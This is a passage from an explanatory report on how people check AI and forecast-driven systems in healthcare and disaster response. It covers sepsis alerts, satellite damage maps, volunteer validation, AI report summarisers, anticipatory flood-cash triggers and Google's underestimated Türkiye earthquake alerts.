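By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Epic also sells a separate sepsis model for children. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports that this model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits in New York, and 22% of cases among Black children. About 3% of its alerts were correct.

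### Why reviewers seldom notice bad inputs

A person who reviews a score usually sees only the score. A risk of 3 out of 100 looks the same whether the blood pressure behind it is five minutes or five hours old. If an input error lowers the score, there may be no alert and so nothing to review. Michigan's first-version alerts covered 18% of stays, so if bad inputs had affected patients at random, 82% of those patients would have had no alert prompting a review. Checking every score by hand is not feasible, since the second version produced 93 scores for the typical Michigan patient.

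A reviewer who opens the record may find the same mistake there. If the chart wrongly gives the weight as 154 kg, the dose that the software calculated from that weight will be consistent with the chart. Reviewers may also not check the chart. The doctors in Festor's simulation did not look at the chart more when the advice was unsafe.

Leakage is even harder to notice because it makes the alerts look right. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert for a patient already on antibiotics for sepsis has good reason to think the model works. Kamran and colleagues could see the problem only by comparing the timing of model scores and clinicians' orders across tens of thousands of hospital stays.

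Reviewers do better when the software shows the few most important inputs beside the score, with the date of each input and its previous value. A doctor who reads "weight 154 kg today, 70 kg in March" next to a fluid dose can find the error in a couple of seconds by looking at the patient.

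## How are damage maps and field reports checked after a disaster?

After an earthquake, relief agencies may be unable to reach a damaged building because the road is blocked, and the people who could describe it may have no working phone. Agencies therefore rely on satellite images and other people's reports, and they often have to check one remote source against another.

### How a damage map is made

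A damage map shows which buildings a disaster has damaged, so that agencies can decide where to send search teams, shelter and food before anyone has surveyed the area. Making one with AI usually takes six steps:

1. The agency obtains images from after the disaster and, if possible, from before it.
2. Software lays building outlines, or footprints, over the images.
3. A person labels some buildings as damaged or intact.
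4. A model learns from these labels and scores the remaining buildings.
5. A person judges a sample of buildings, and the software compares those judgements with the map.
6. The agency releases the map with a description of its limits.

A model trained on past disasters can skip the third step, but it may do worse on a new one. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2025) found that the model that performed best on disasters represented in its training data generalised poorly to others.

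After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab built a damage assessment model for the city of Mandalay alone. According to *Microsoft’s AI-assisted damage assessment is playing a pivotal role* (O'Brien, 2025), clouds obscured the first images, but a second satellite took usable ones a few hours later. The model found 515 buildings with 80% to 100% damage and 1,524 with 20% to 80%. Microsoft shared the results with aid groups within three days, as a preliminary guide that needed verification on the ground. The article gives no error rate, so readers cannot tell whether the true number of badly damaged buildings was closer to 400 or 800.

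The lab has since turned this approach into HASTE, a web platform that analysts can use without writing code. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) describe its two methods in *HASTE*. In the first, the analyst draws shapes on the post-disaster image to mark examples of damaged buildings, intact buildings and background. A model trained on that one scene then classifies every pixel, and the software calculates what share of each building's footprint looks damaged. The analyst can also outline a large area with no damage, and the training then penalises the model for predicting damage there. One round of labelling, training and review takes one to two hours.

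In the second method, an existing image model converts each building into a list of numbers, the analyst clicks on a few buildings to label them, and a simple classifier scores the rest. The classifier needs only three labelled buildings to start and updates within seconds. In tests on past disasters, the best image models reached an AUROC of 0.84 with 1% of the training buildings labelled and about 0.92 with half labelled. HASTE's default image model, which is faster and cheaper, reached 0.70 and 0.84 respectively.

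In the HASTE workflow, people label examples, correct the labels after seeing the results, judge the validation sample, and decide how much of a building must be damaged for it to count as damaged. If one analyst does all of this, a mistake can go unnoticed. For example, an analyst who mistakes half-built roofs for collapsed ones will train the model to make the same mistake and then mark its wrong predictions as correct. A second person should therefore judge the validation sample.

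### What the Hurricane Melissa checks measured

After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the lab mapped four areas with HASTE's first method. For three of these areas, Robinson and colleagues report sensitivity (which they call recall) and positive predictive value (precision) from validation samples. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

| Area | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Missed, per 1,000 damaged buildings | Falsely flagged, per 1,000 damaged buildings |
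|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black River | 96% | 82% | 40 | 211 |
| Montego Bay | 86% | 71% | 140 | 351 |
| St. Elizabeth | 76% | 91% | 240 | 75 |

A missed building may mean that nobody searches the rubble for survivors in the first days, or that a family gets no roofing material weeks later. A false flag sends a team to an intact building while others wait. If each such visit wastes 20 minutes, a map with Montego Bay's error rates wastes about 92 more team-hours per 1,000 damaged buildings than one with St. Elizabeth's, but it also identifies 100 more of those buildings. The extra visits are probably worthwhile during a search for survivors, but perhaps not when engineers are inspecting homes for repair grants.

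These positive predictive values would be lower in a place with less damage. The lab estimated that 62% of the larger buildings in Black River were damaged. At that base rate, the two percentages imply that the map also flagged about a third of the undamaged buildings. If 12% of buildings were damaged and the model made errors at the same rates, only about 28% of its flags would be correct.

Cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building footprints in Black River and 17,000 of the 61,000 in Montego Bay. HASTE marks these buildings as unknown, which is safer than showing them as intact. The lab estimated that 31,000 buildings larger than 50 square metres were damaged in Black River (95% confidence interval 26,000 to 37,000). If that is 62% of all buildings that size, there are about 50,000 of them, but only 45,000 footprints of any size were visible. The estimate therefore seems to include some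 buildings hidden by cloud. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for the possibility that hidden buildings were damaged at a different rate from visible ones.

### How many buildings must a person check?

To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a reviewer needs a random sample of about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*².

The sample is largest when *p* is 50%, so that is the safe assumption before the check begins.

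| Margin | Buildings to check |
|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 97 |
| ±5 points | 385 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 |

Halving the margin of error requires checking four times as many buildings. The size of the town matters much less. If there are *N* buildings in all, the reviewer can divide the sample size *n* by 1 + (*n* − 1) ÷ *N*. This is the finite-population correction, which HASTE also applies. For a margin of 5 points, it reduces the sample from 385 to 278 in a town of 1,000 buildings, but only to 384 in a city of 110,000. The interval for Black River is about as wide as a simple random sample of 75 buildings would give.

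These numbers count only the buildings used to calculate each rate. Measuring positive predictive value requires flagged buildings, which are easy to find. Measuring sensitivity requires buildings that are really damaged, and it takes 246 of them to estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points. A random sample would need about 400 buildings to include that many if 62% were damaged, 2,050 if 12% were, and 24,600 if 1% were.

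Sampling flagged and unflagged buildings separately reduces the work but can leave the number of missed buildings very uncertain. Suppose a map flags 1,000 of 10,000 buildings, and a reviewer checks 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. If 160 of the flagged buildings are damaged, the map has found about 800 damaged buildings. If 2 of the unflagged buildings are damaged, it has missed about 90 of the other 9,000, and its sensitivity (the share of damaged buildings it flags) is about 90%. Because the estimate of missed buildings rests on only 2 cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 321, which puts the sensitivity between 71% and 99%. Any extra checking should therefore go mostly to unflagged buildings.

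An agency also needs the error rates to compare two maps of the same place. The lab mapped Toamasina, a city in Madagascar, in February 2026 after Cyclone Gezani, and mapped parts of it again in March. Many buildings that looked damaged in February looked undamaged in March. Robinson and colleagues warn that this change could partly reflect disagreement between the two maps rather than repair. In the validation samples, 79% of February's flags were correct, and the March map detected 83% of damaged buildings. If the two maps' errors were independent and nothing had been repaired, then of every 100 buildings flagged in February, the March map would miss about 13 of the 79 that were damaged and correctly leave most of the other 21 unflagged. About a third of the flagged buildings would therefore seem to have been repaired.

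### Why checking images is not the same as checking the ground

The people who judged the Jamaican samples used images taken from above, as the model did. These images don't show a cracked column or a collapsed floor under an intact roof. Suppose that 30 of every 100 damaged buildings have only hidden damage like this. A map that includes 96% of the buildings with visible damage would then include about 67 of the 100.

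The lab has compared its maps with field data less often. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, an earlier version of the method had a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 86% when checked against a field survey. Tornadoes often tear off roofs, so their damage is easier to see from above than much earthquake damage.

Results were worse after the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) tested two AI damage maps on 25 hospitals and 13 dialysis centres. One map came from a team that included Microsoft, and the other from Google and the World Food Programme. Each map found 3 of the 7 damaged facilities, a sensitivity of 43%, and the specificities were 94% and 97%. Because so few facilities were damaged, the 95% confidence interval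 for sensitivity runs from 10% to 82%.

The source of the ground truth may have affected this result. Two people judged hospital damage from satellite images, and by that standard the Microsoft map found all 3 damaged hospitals and the Google map found 2. For the dialysis centres, the researchers used records from the Turkish Nephrological Institute. Of the 4 damaged centres, the Microsoft map found none and the Google map found 1. Hospitals are also larger and easier to see, which may explain part of the difference.

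Some errors came from the building footprints. Of 50 facilities the researchers examined closely, 13 had a Microsoft footprint that merged several small buildings into one. At 6 facilities, one or both maps did not flag a building that was already rubble. Robinson and colleagues suggest this may be because rubble outside a building's footprint does not count towards its score.

The researchers found more of the damaged facilities when they used the maps to judge neighbourhoods. They treated a facility as probably damaged if its grid cell, an eighth of a square kilometre in area, was among the worst-hit quarter. The Microsoft map then identified 5 of the 7 damaged facilities and the Google map 4, but specificity fell to 87% and 84% respectively. An agency could reasonably use such a map to choose where to set up a field hospital, but not to decide whether a particular hospital is safe to enter.

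Even an expert's reading of an optical image may be a poor standard for checking damage maps. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites*, a study of the same earthquakes, found that radar maps outperformed maps made from optical images, whether a machine learning model or a person had interpreted the images. Radar also works through cloud, but people find its results hard to confirm by eye.

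The earthquakes that struck Venezuela on 24 June 2026 produced very different counts of damaged buildings:

- The World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026) gives the official count in mid-July as 856 affected buildings, including 190 that had collapsed.
- HASTE flagged 8,400 buildings on the coast of La Guaira, the worst-hit state.
- Researchers using satellite radar estimated that 58,870 buildings were probably damaged or destroyed across the region, according to The Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage*.

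RSOE EDIS, a disaster-monitoring service, reported that the radar researchers described their figure as a preliminary indicator that nobody had verified on the ground. The official count may be too low if it covers only the buildings that inspectors had reached. The three counts also cover different areas and probably use different definitions of damage.

The number of buildings counted as damaged can change several times over depending on how damage is defined. In the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* dataset, an AI model marked 6,741 buildings in three coastal towns as damaged, but only 1,538 remain if the "minor" class is excluded. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, criticise the field's inconsistent definitions and point out that "possibly damaged", a common class, describes the mapper's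 uncertainty rather than the state of the building.

Field checks can change plans substantially. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) first estimated that the earthquakes had left 1.2 million tonnes of debris. Sharper images and field validation raised the estimate to 2.1 million tonnes by mid-July, according to UNDP's *The power of data* (2026). At 10 tonnes a truck, the increase amounts to 90,000 more truckloads.

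### Experts, AI-assisted analysts and volunteers

Experts still make most of the damage maps from the European Union's Copernicus emergency service by interpreting images, according to Cioppa and colleagues. The service can deliver a map within hours, but the work is slow, expensive and hard to expand when several disasters happen at once. *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning* describes how Copernicus mapped 20 areas after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, mostly by city block rather than by building. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre then checked the quality of the maps, but a second expert examining the same images cannot see hidden damage either.

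The United Nations Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) also used to compare images by hand, but now has an AI tool developed with Google Research and the UN's DISHA initiative. Bromley, Jauer and Matias describe the first version in *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response*. A general model highlights areas of likely damage, analysts label a sample of buildings, a second model learns from those labels and classifies the rest, and an analyst corrects the map before release. In tests on nine past emergencies, the tool let the team cover seven times the area and produce first findings in a sixth of the time. It was at least 75% accurate when it had a large, balanced sample, but the best models needed at least 500 examples of each class, which is more than a place with 300 damaged buildings can supply.

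UNOSAT began using the tool in real emergencies in late 2025, according to UN Global Pulse, the UN innovation lab that leads DISHA. After Hurricane Melissa, the tool scored more than 385,000 buildings. An analyst who spent five seconds on each would need about 535 hours, so the final review probably has to rely on samples and areas of concern. In the newer version, analysts can produce a first map without labelling any local buildings. This saves time but removes a step in which they would look closely at the scene.

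UN Global Pulse reports a similarity (r²) of 0.84 to 0.94 between the AI's maps of Melissa's damage and those made by hand. r² measures how closely the amount of damage on one map rises and falls with the amount on the other, not the share of buildings classified correctly. If the AI found exactly half as much damage as the analysts in every district, r² would still be 1. Two maps could also agree on the number of damaged buildings in each district but mark different buildings. *Remote Sensing of Wildland Fire-Induced Risk Assessment at the Community Level*, a 2018 study of a Canadian wildfire, compared satellite counts with ground counts in eight communities and found an r² of 0.97. It also reported a slope of 0.97, which means the counts themselves were close. UN Global Pulse gives no slope and no error rate for single buildings.

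In Venezuela, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity that coordinates volunteer mappers, asked volunteers to check AI results in the MapSwipe app. Each volunteer looked at images of small areas that the team's own model, Microsoft's model or both had flagged, and marked each area as damaged or not sure. The team's *Validated damage areas* counts an area as confirmed if more than half of the volunteers who checked it marked it as damaged, and as uncertain otherwise. The team left out the radar results because volunteers could not confirm them by eye. About 600 people took part over four days, according to the team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*.

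Voting works well when people make different mistakes. If each volunteer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of 5 volunteers is right 84% of the time, and that of 15 is right 95% of the time. Zooniverse's *Planetary Response Network* (2026), another volunteer project, set a limit of 15 votes for each of its 637 Venezuelan images of roads and bridges. But if a shadow that looks like rubble misleads 70% of volunteers, the majority vote of 5 is right only 16% of the time, and that of 15 only 5%. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team lists shared errors and split votes among its lessons, and says remote checks need to be combined with field data.

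The volunteers saw only flagged areas, so nobody can use their votes to measure sensitivity. "Not sure" covers both areas that looked intact and images too poor to judge, so nobody can tell from the votes how many flags were false. Adding some unflagged areas and a "no visible damage" button would help with both problems. It might also reduce automation bias, because volunteers would no longer know that an AI had flagged everything they saw.

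The team warns that damage in Caracas is mostly inside buildings or in weak lower storeys, which satellites looking straight down cannot see. Its model marked about 9% of the city's buildings as damaged, most of them only slightly. The World Bank cites reports of damage at about 34% of schools in the Capital District, which includes central Caracas. Schools may be more vulnerable than other buildings, but the gap suggests that the map misses a lot of damage. More volunteers would not solve this, because the images do not show the damage.

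### Checking surveys and AI summaries

A damage map does not show whether people have food, medicine or somewhere to sleep, so agencies rely on surveys and reports for that. Many surveyors enter answers into KoboToolbox, an open-source system that works offline. Its co-founders, Vinck and Pham, say in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* that digital collection has reduced entry errors, though they don't give a rate. A surveyor can also clarify an unclear answer during the interview, while an analyst who finds "water: 3" a week later may never learn whether it meant three litres or three days.

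KoboToolbox uses AI to transcribe and translate interviews, and its developers are working on software that detects an incomplete answer and suggests a follow-up question. Vinck and Pham warn that AI also affects what an agency asks and which answers it keeps. If a translation turns "we are afraid to go to the well" into "we do not go to the well", the agency may repair the well instead of posting a guard there. If the agency keeps the original recordings, a speaker of the language can check a sample of the translations. Vinck and Pham also oppose using a language model to simulate a community's answers. Such a model can only repeat patterns in existing data, so its answers can't reflect a recent change, such as a well that ran dry yesterday.

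AI programs that summarise reports need checks on their sources and on what they do with them. GANNET SituationHub, from the organisation Data Friendly Space, finds passages in a collection of documents and uses a language model to combine them into an overview of a crisis. People choose which sources it may use. Mahanta and Johnson, in *Beyond the algorithm*, describe three failures that got past this first check:

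- After the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, the system took in government propaganda that looked like ordinary crisis reporting. The Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed it during a manual review, and staff removed it.
- The system cited a UNICEF document but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon.
- In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, it combined information from Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how much worse conditions were in Gaza. Developers reconfigured it to report on each governorate separately.

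Each failure needs a different check. Someone who knows the country can recognise propaganda. A reviewer has to open the cited passage to catch the Cameroon error, because the citation itself looks correct. Errors from combining areas are harder to notice, because every source may be accurate. If 90% of people in one area and 20% in another lack clean water, and the two populations are equal, the combined figure of 55% is wrong for both areas.

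Data Friendly Space reviews outputs more closely when the stakes are higher, so a summary that affects how aid is allocated gets more attention than background information. Mahanta and Johnson do not report how often GANNET makes errors. An agency could measure this by checking a random sample of claims against their sources. If a reviewer checks 60 claims and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, or two errors in a summary with 40 claims. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector* recommends recording every time a person changes or rejects an AI's output. Such a record shows where the system often fails but leaves out the errors that reviewers missed.

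### One witness, many reports

Agencies often treat a claim as confirmed when several sources report it, but those sources may share an origin. Suppose the chance that a clinic has closed is 10%, and each source is four times as likely to report a closure if the clinic has closed as if it is still open. One report raises the probability to 31%, and five independent reports raise it to 99%. If four of the five sources copied the first, the probability is still 31%.

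It can be hard to see when one source has copied another. ACAPS's *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026) lists five sources for a statement about medical needs in Venezuela that mentions confirmed or possible damage to as many as 848 health facilities. The sources are two UN-linked bodies, Data Friendly Space and two news channels. They may have gathered their information separately, but a reader cannot tell from the list. By mid-July, assessors had examined 73 facilities in three areas and found damage at 27, according to the World Bank.

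A summariser can make copied reports look independent by rewriting five copies of a claim as "multiple sources report". Software can detect copied text, but it may miss a paraphrase or a translation. For each report, a reviewer can check who saw the event, when and where, and then count the witnesses. An unusual figure or a misspelt place name that appears in several reports suggests a common origin. If the reviewer cannot trace a report, it is safer not to count it as a separate confirmation.

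Damage maps can also share errors. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team is more confident that an area is damaged when several AI sources flag it. But its own model and Microsoft's both used optical images of the Venezuelan coast from Planet and Vantor, so the same haze or shadow could cause errors in both. Agreement with radar data is stronger evidence because radar measures something different.

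Neither ACAPS nor Mahanta and Johnson measure how often copied reports are mistaken for independent confirmation. An agency could estimate this by tracing a random sample of its "confirmed" claims back to the original witnesses.

### When an area goes silent

Copying makes a claim look better supported than it is, and a broken phone network can hide people's needs. In La Guaira, the loss of connectivity reached 90%, according to the World Bank. Suppose one town has 1,000 households in need and a working network, and another has 3,000 households in need but has lost 90% of its connections. If a fifth of the households that can get through ask for help, the first town sends 200 requests and the second sends 60. A program that ranks towns by requests would put the first town ahead, even though the second has three times as many households in need.

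*What deploying AI in humanitarian response teaches us in practice* (Utkar, 2026) describes this error in tools that forecast crisis impacts. Displacement reports and market prices were often late or missing in conflict zones and remote regions, and the risk scores there sometimes looked lower than conditions on the ground suggested. Analysts who recognise the problem mark these regions for closer review. Utkar does not report how often the scores were too low.

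If an agency knows what share of connections still work, it can divide the number of requests by that share. The first town's figure stays at 200 and the second's rises to 600, which ranks the towns correctly. The correction is rough, because the households that can still get through may be better off than the rest. It can't be used when no connections work, because the number of requests and the share are both zero.

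Losing all contact with a village can be evidence of damage. Suppose that 10% of villages in a region are badly damaged, that 60% of those lose all contact, and that 5% of the others do so for ordinary reasons. Of 1,000 villages, 60 badly damaged ones and 45 others would lose contact. A village that lost contact would therefore have a 57% chance of being badly damaged, compared with 10% for a village chosen at random.

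An agency needs to know which reports to expect so that it can notice when one is missing. It can list the clinics, schools and local officials that normally report each day, and have software raise an alert when one does not. It needs a similar list for maps. In *Mapping to support the Venezuela earthquake response*, an online discussion, a volunteer offered to share a list of places that no damage map yet covered, where MapSwipe volunteers had nothing to check. The display should mark these places as "no data". An agency with one spare helicopter flight may learn more by sending it to a valley that has sent no reports than to a town that has already sent 200 requests.

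## Can the human review be done before the emergency?

Most of the reviews described so far happen while someone is waiting for help. An agency can avoid that delay by debating a rule beforehand and then following it without approving each case. Aid agencies do this for floods and droughts, where a forecast may give them days or weeks to act. Operators of earthquake warning systems have to work this way because they have only seconds.

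### Money released by a forecast

After a flood, cash often takes two to three months to reach households, partly because agencies first have to raise money and check which families the water reached. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) studies a faster approach called anticipatory action. Donors, governments and aid agencies agree in advance how much money each agency will get, what it will do with the money, and which forecast threshold, called a trigger, will release it.

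Many plans have two triggers. The readiness trigger uses an early, less reliable forecast and releases money for preparation. The activation trigger uses a later, better forecast and releases money for the aid itself. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Triggering Anticipatory Action for Floods in Nepal* describes how this worked in October 2022. On 2 October, the forecast for the Karnali river basin crossed the readiness threshold, and the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) paid out $3.2 million. Agencies could spend only about 3% of it at first and used $90,000 to send warnings and move supplies. On 7 October, the forecast crossed the activation threshold, which released the rest for cash, hygiene kits and water purification tablets. The river peaked two days later.

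### The Bangladesh flood triggers

*Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) evaluated a UN pilot for floods on the Jamuna river. The pilot's two triggers both used forecasts for Bahadurabad, a gauging station at the upstream end of the floodplain.

| Trigger | Lead time | Source of the forecast | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | 10 days | Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European model | More than a 50% chance that the flow will pass 100,000 cubic metres per second for three days, a 1-in-5-year flood |
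| Activation | 5 days | Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre | Water 0.85 metres above the government's danger level |

GloFAS feeds weather forecasts into a model of how rain runs off the land, and the national centre simulates how water moves down the river. Neither forecast relies on machine learning to predict the river.

The designers chose the second threshold partly by asking residents when they leave home. Residents said they have to leave once water covers the floor of the house, which happens at about one metre above the danger level. The designers then subtracted 15 centimetres because the five-day forecast was off by 15 to 30 centimetres on average. That margin may be too small. Hassan found that forecasts made four or five days ahead ran 30 to 40 centimetres too low, so a flood that would cover the floors might appear in the forecast at only 60 to 70 centimetres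 above the danger level. The trigger would then not be met until a later forecast, which leaves less time to help.

Hassan also checked the two triggers against river data going back to 1987:

| | Water passed the activation level | Water stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness level reached | 1988, 2019 | 1995, 2003, 2004 |
| Readiness level not reached | 2013, 2016, 2017 | All other years |

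The readiness trigger therefore had a positive predictive value and a sensitivity of 40% (two of five in each case). With so few floods, the true value of each could plausibly be from 5% to 85%. The check also appears to have used modelled flows and recorded water levels instead of past forecasts. If so, it probably makes the 10-day forecast look more accurate than it is, and it does not show how often the activation trigger would have been wrong.

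These error rates are less alarming because the readiness trigger does not release all the aid and a false start costs little. If each false start cost as much as Nepal's preparations in 2022, three would waste $270,000, or about 8% of one full release. Under the Bangladesh plan, a missed readiness trigger would reduce preparation time but not block the aid, because CERF could release money on the activation trigger alone.

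### The July 2020 flood

On Saturday 4 July 2020, a holiday, GloFAS gave a 50% chance of a 1-in-5-year flow from mid-July, while the national forecast showed the river falling over the next five days. The plan did not require the two forecasts to agree, so the monitoring team, led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent Society, declared that the readiness trigger had been met. CERF allocated the money within four hours, faster than it ever had before.

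The activation trigger followed on 11 July. The river passed the threshold on 14 July, a day earlier than forecast, and stayed above it for six and a half days. By the time the water became life-threatening, more than 220,000 people had received help.

An official deciding on the day might reasonably have waited for the national forecast to change, losing up to a week of preparation. In Hassan's historical check, an official who doubted the readiness trigger would have been right three times out of five. Starting early was still the better policy, because a false start wastes so little. People can weigh false starts against lost preparation time more easily before the season than on a holiday afternoon with two conflicting forecasts.

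Human judgement still affected the outcome, because even an automatic release can depend on estimates that people make the same day. The national forecast covered only five days, so the monitoring team consulted other models to judge whether the water would stay high for three days. Staff at the national centre also used expert opinion to enter some of the forecast's inputs by hand.

The plan was less accurate about where the flood would do most harm. It predicted severe effects in 133 unions (the lowest tier of local government), and the national centre's flood map later showed 129, but the counts for individual districts differed. In Kurigram, for instance, the plan predicted 24 unions and the map showed 41. Across all five districts, the plan must have missed at least 21 of the unions on the map and included at least 25 that were not on it. Nobody had surveyed the ground to check which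 was right.

Few payments seem to have gone to people who did not need them. In a survey of recipients, about 81% said the flood had affected them severely, and about 1% said it had not affected them. The flood inundated about a million households, but the survey could not count those that received nothing.

By design, the pilot also did not respond to an earlier flood. The river passed the threshold on 29 June but stayed above it for only 39 hours, and the plan required a forecast of 72 hours above it.

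A threshold can also become outdated. The designers meant the activation trigger to identify roughly a 1-in-10-year flood, but the river passed that level in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests that climate change and silt in the channel may be responsible. If a fund for rare disasters pays out most years, it may run short when a much worse flood comes. The plan's partners have since made the readiness trigger stricter. Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025) gives it as a 1-in-10-year flow.

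### Does it help to pay early?

Christian and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. Each household received $115 in Nepal or $41 in Bangladesh, and the researchers varied only the timing. One group received the money within days of the flood's peak, and another four to six weeks after it.

When the researchers first surveyed the households, only the early group had been paid. About 76% of the later group had an acceptable diet, and the share was 4.2 percentage points higher in the early group. The early group also relied less on measures such as skipping meals and scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on life satisfaction. Once the later group had been paid too, the two groups were about equally well off, so paying early helped families sooner without leaving them worse off afterwards.

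In Bangladesh, a third group waited two months for the payment. Six weeks after the early payment, the families who had received it were still eating better than those in the waiting group. The differences had mostly disappeared by the last survey.

A fast trigger does not guarantee that aid arrives before the disaster. In Nepal, the first anticipatory payments went out two days after the river peaked, and some households waited two weeks or more. In Bangladesh, mobile money reached families two days before the peak. An agency that removes a day of case-by-case approval gains little if it then takes a week to hand out cash.

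The trial also did not measure the effects of false alarms, because real floods followed both activations and the researchers chose the recipients in every group beforehand. Early payment therefore could not send money to the wrong families more often than late payment. A needless payment still helps a poor household, but the agency cannot spend that money on a family whose home floods the next month.

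Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The importance of being early?*, found that cash sent five days before the 2020 flood peak in Bangladesh reduced asset losses and improved welfare for three months. They did not randomise the payments but compared households using administrative limits that arose during the rushed roll-out, as an earlier version, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), explains. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but the payment clearly arrived before the peak.

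Comparisons between disasters are even weaker evidence. Agencies in Somalia spent $24 million on early action before the 2023 floods, and 188 people died, 90% fewer than in similar conditions in 1997. According to Welsh Country's *Urgent Action Needed to Protect Somalia from Weather Event*, researchers led by Cardiff University said they could not confidently credit early action with the lower death toll, because people were exposed to far less extreme rain in 2023.

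### Activations in 2025 and 2026

Nigeria's flood plan is one of the few to include an AI forecast. It uses GloFAS and Google's Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). Flood Hub predicts river floods with a neural network trained on past river data. If Google retrained the network, its forecasts might cross the same threshold more or less often, so the plan's partners would need to test the trigger on past floods again.

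The plan was activated in September 2025 for the Benue river in Adamawa State, releasing $7 million. Agencies reached about 350,000 people, and the World Food Programme (WFP) paid more than 83,500 of them within 72 hours. It is unclear how much the AI contributed. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) attributes the decision to a GloFAS forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days, and does not mention Google's model.

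WFP activated the plan in only four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region. A trigger's sensitivity at one river station is not evidence about places that the plan leaves out. WFP also had no contingency money or food stocks left in case the flooding worsened.

Flash floods leave less time for any trigger. In April 2026, WFP used a trigger in north-eastern Bangladesh that combined rainfall forecasts with river levels to reduce false alarms. Some places were already under water by the day the technical working group confirmed the trigger.

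Droughts allow much longer preparation. As a strong El Niño (a periodic Pacific warming that changes rainfall worldwide) developed in 2026, UN relief chief Fletcher (2026) said in *UN Relief Chief Calls for Early Action* that CERF had up to $100 million ready and that more than $20 million had already gone to six countries. In July, South Sudan triggered its first drought plan, for nearly 66,000 people, according to allAfrica's *As a Mighty El Niño Deepens Global Hunger, Early Action Pays Off*.

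El Niño also raised the risk of floods on the Shabelle river, which flows from Ethiopia into Somalia. According to lifePR's *Wie vorausschauende Hilfe bei El Niño Leben und Lebensgrundlagen schützt*, the aid organisation ADRA reached its readiness trigger there in early October and paid residents to strengthen dykes. The next stage depends on the river level and leaves about a week to act before the water overflows.

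### May officials overrule the trigger?

The Bangladesh pilot gave nobody an explicit veto. The Resident Coordinator, the UN's senior official in the country, could call a meeting once the forecast crossed a threshold, but the meeting was for coordinating the response. Nepal's activation trigger required an alert from the national hydrology department, so officials there could in effect stop a release by not issuing one. In Nigeria, government agencies confirmed the forecasts before the release, according to Anticipation Hub's *The UN and partners deliver anticipatory actions ahead of floods in Nigeria* (2025). IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, reported that the Nigerian Red Cross had also compared several forecasts before activating its own plan in 2024.

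A veto helps only if officials are good at spotting false alarms. Suppose a needless release does 1 unit of harm and stopping a needed one does 3. By the reasoning used for the action threshold, officials' objections should stop a release only if they are right more than three times out of four.

An agency could record objections without acting on them and see how often they were right, but this would take decades for rare floods. The UN-coordinated plan in Bangladesh activated only in 2020 and 2024, according to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025). The agency could learn this sooner by showing officials archived forecasts from past seasons, with the dates removed, and asking which releases they would have stopped.

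### Türkiye's earthquakes and the missing alarms

Earthquake warnings leave no time for a person to review and veto each one. Damaging waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they would cover another 70 kilometres during a 20-second human check, before anyone received a warning.

Google's Android Earthquake Alerts system detects shaking through the motion sensors in people's phones, estimates the earthquake's size, and sends alerts to phones the waves have not yet reached. The lower alert level, "Be Aware", is an ordinary notification for light shaking, while the higher level, "Take Action", is loud enough to wake people.

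At 4:17 a.m. on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye. Google's Android alert system estimated the magnitude at 4.5 after about seven seconds, and its estimate never rose above 4.9, according to Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes*. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a 7.8 earthquake releases about 22,000 times as much energy as a 4.9.

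Google sent only 469 "Take Action" alerts for this earthquake. BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity* reported that about 10 million people were close enough to receive one, with up to 35 seconds of warning. Google told the BBC that half a million people had received the quieter alert. Euronews (2025) gives the same figures.

In July 2023, a Google spokesperson told Android Authority (2023) that the system detected both of that day's major earthquakes and was only a supplement to official warnings. Detection was too easy a standard, because the system detected the first earthquake but underestimated its size so much that most people in danger got no alarm.

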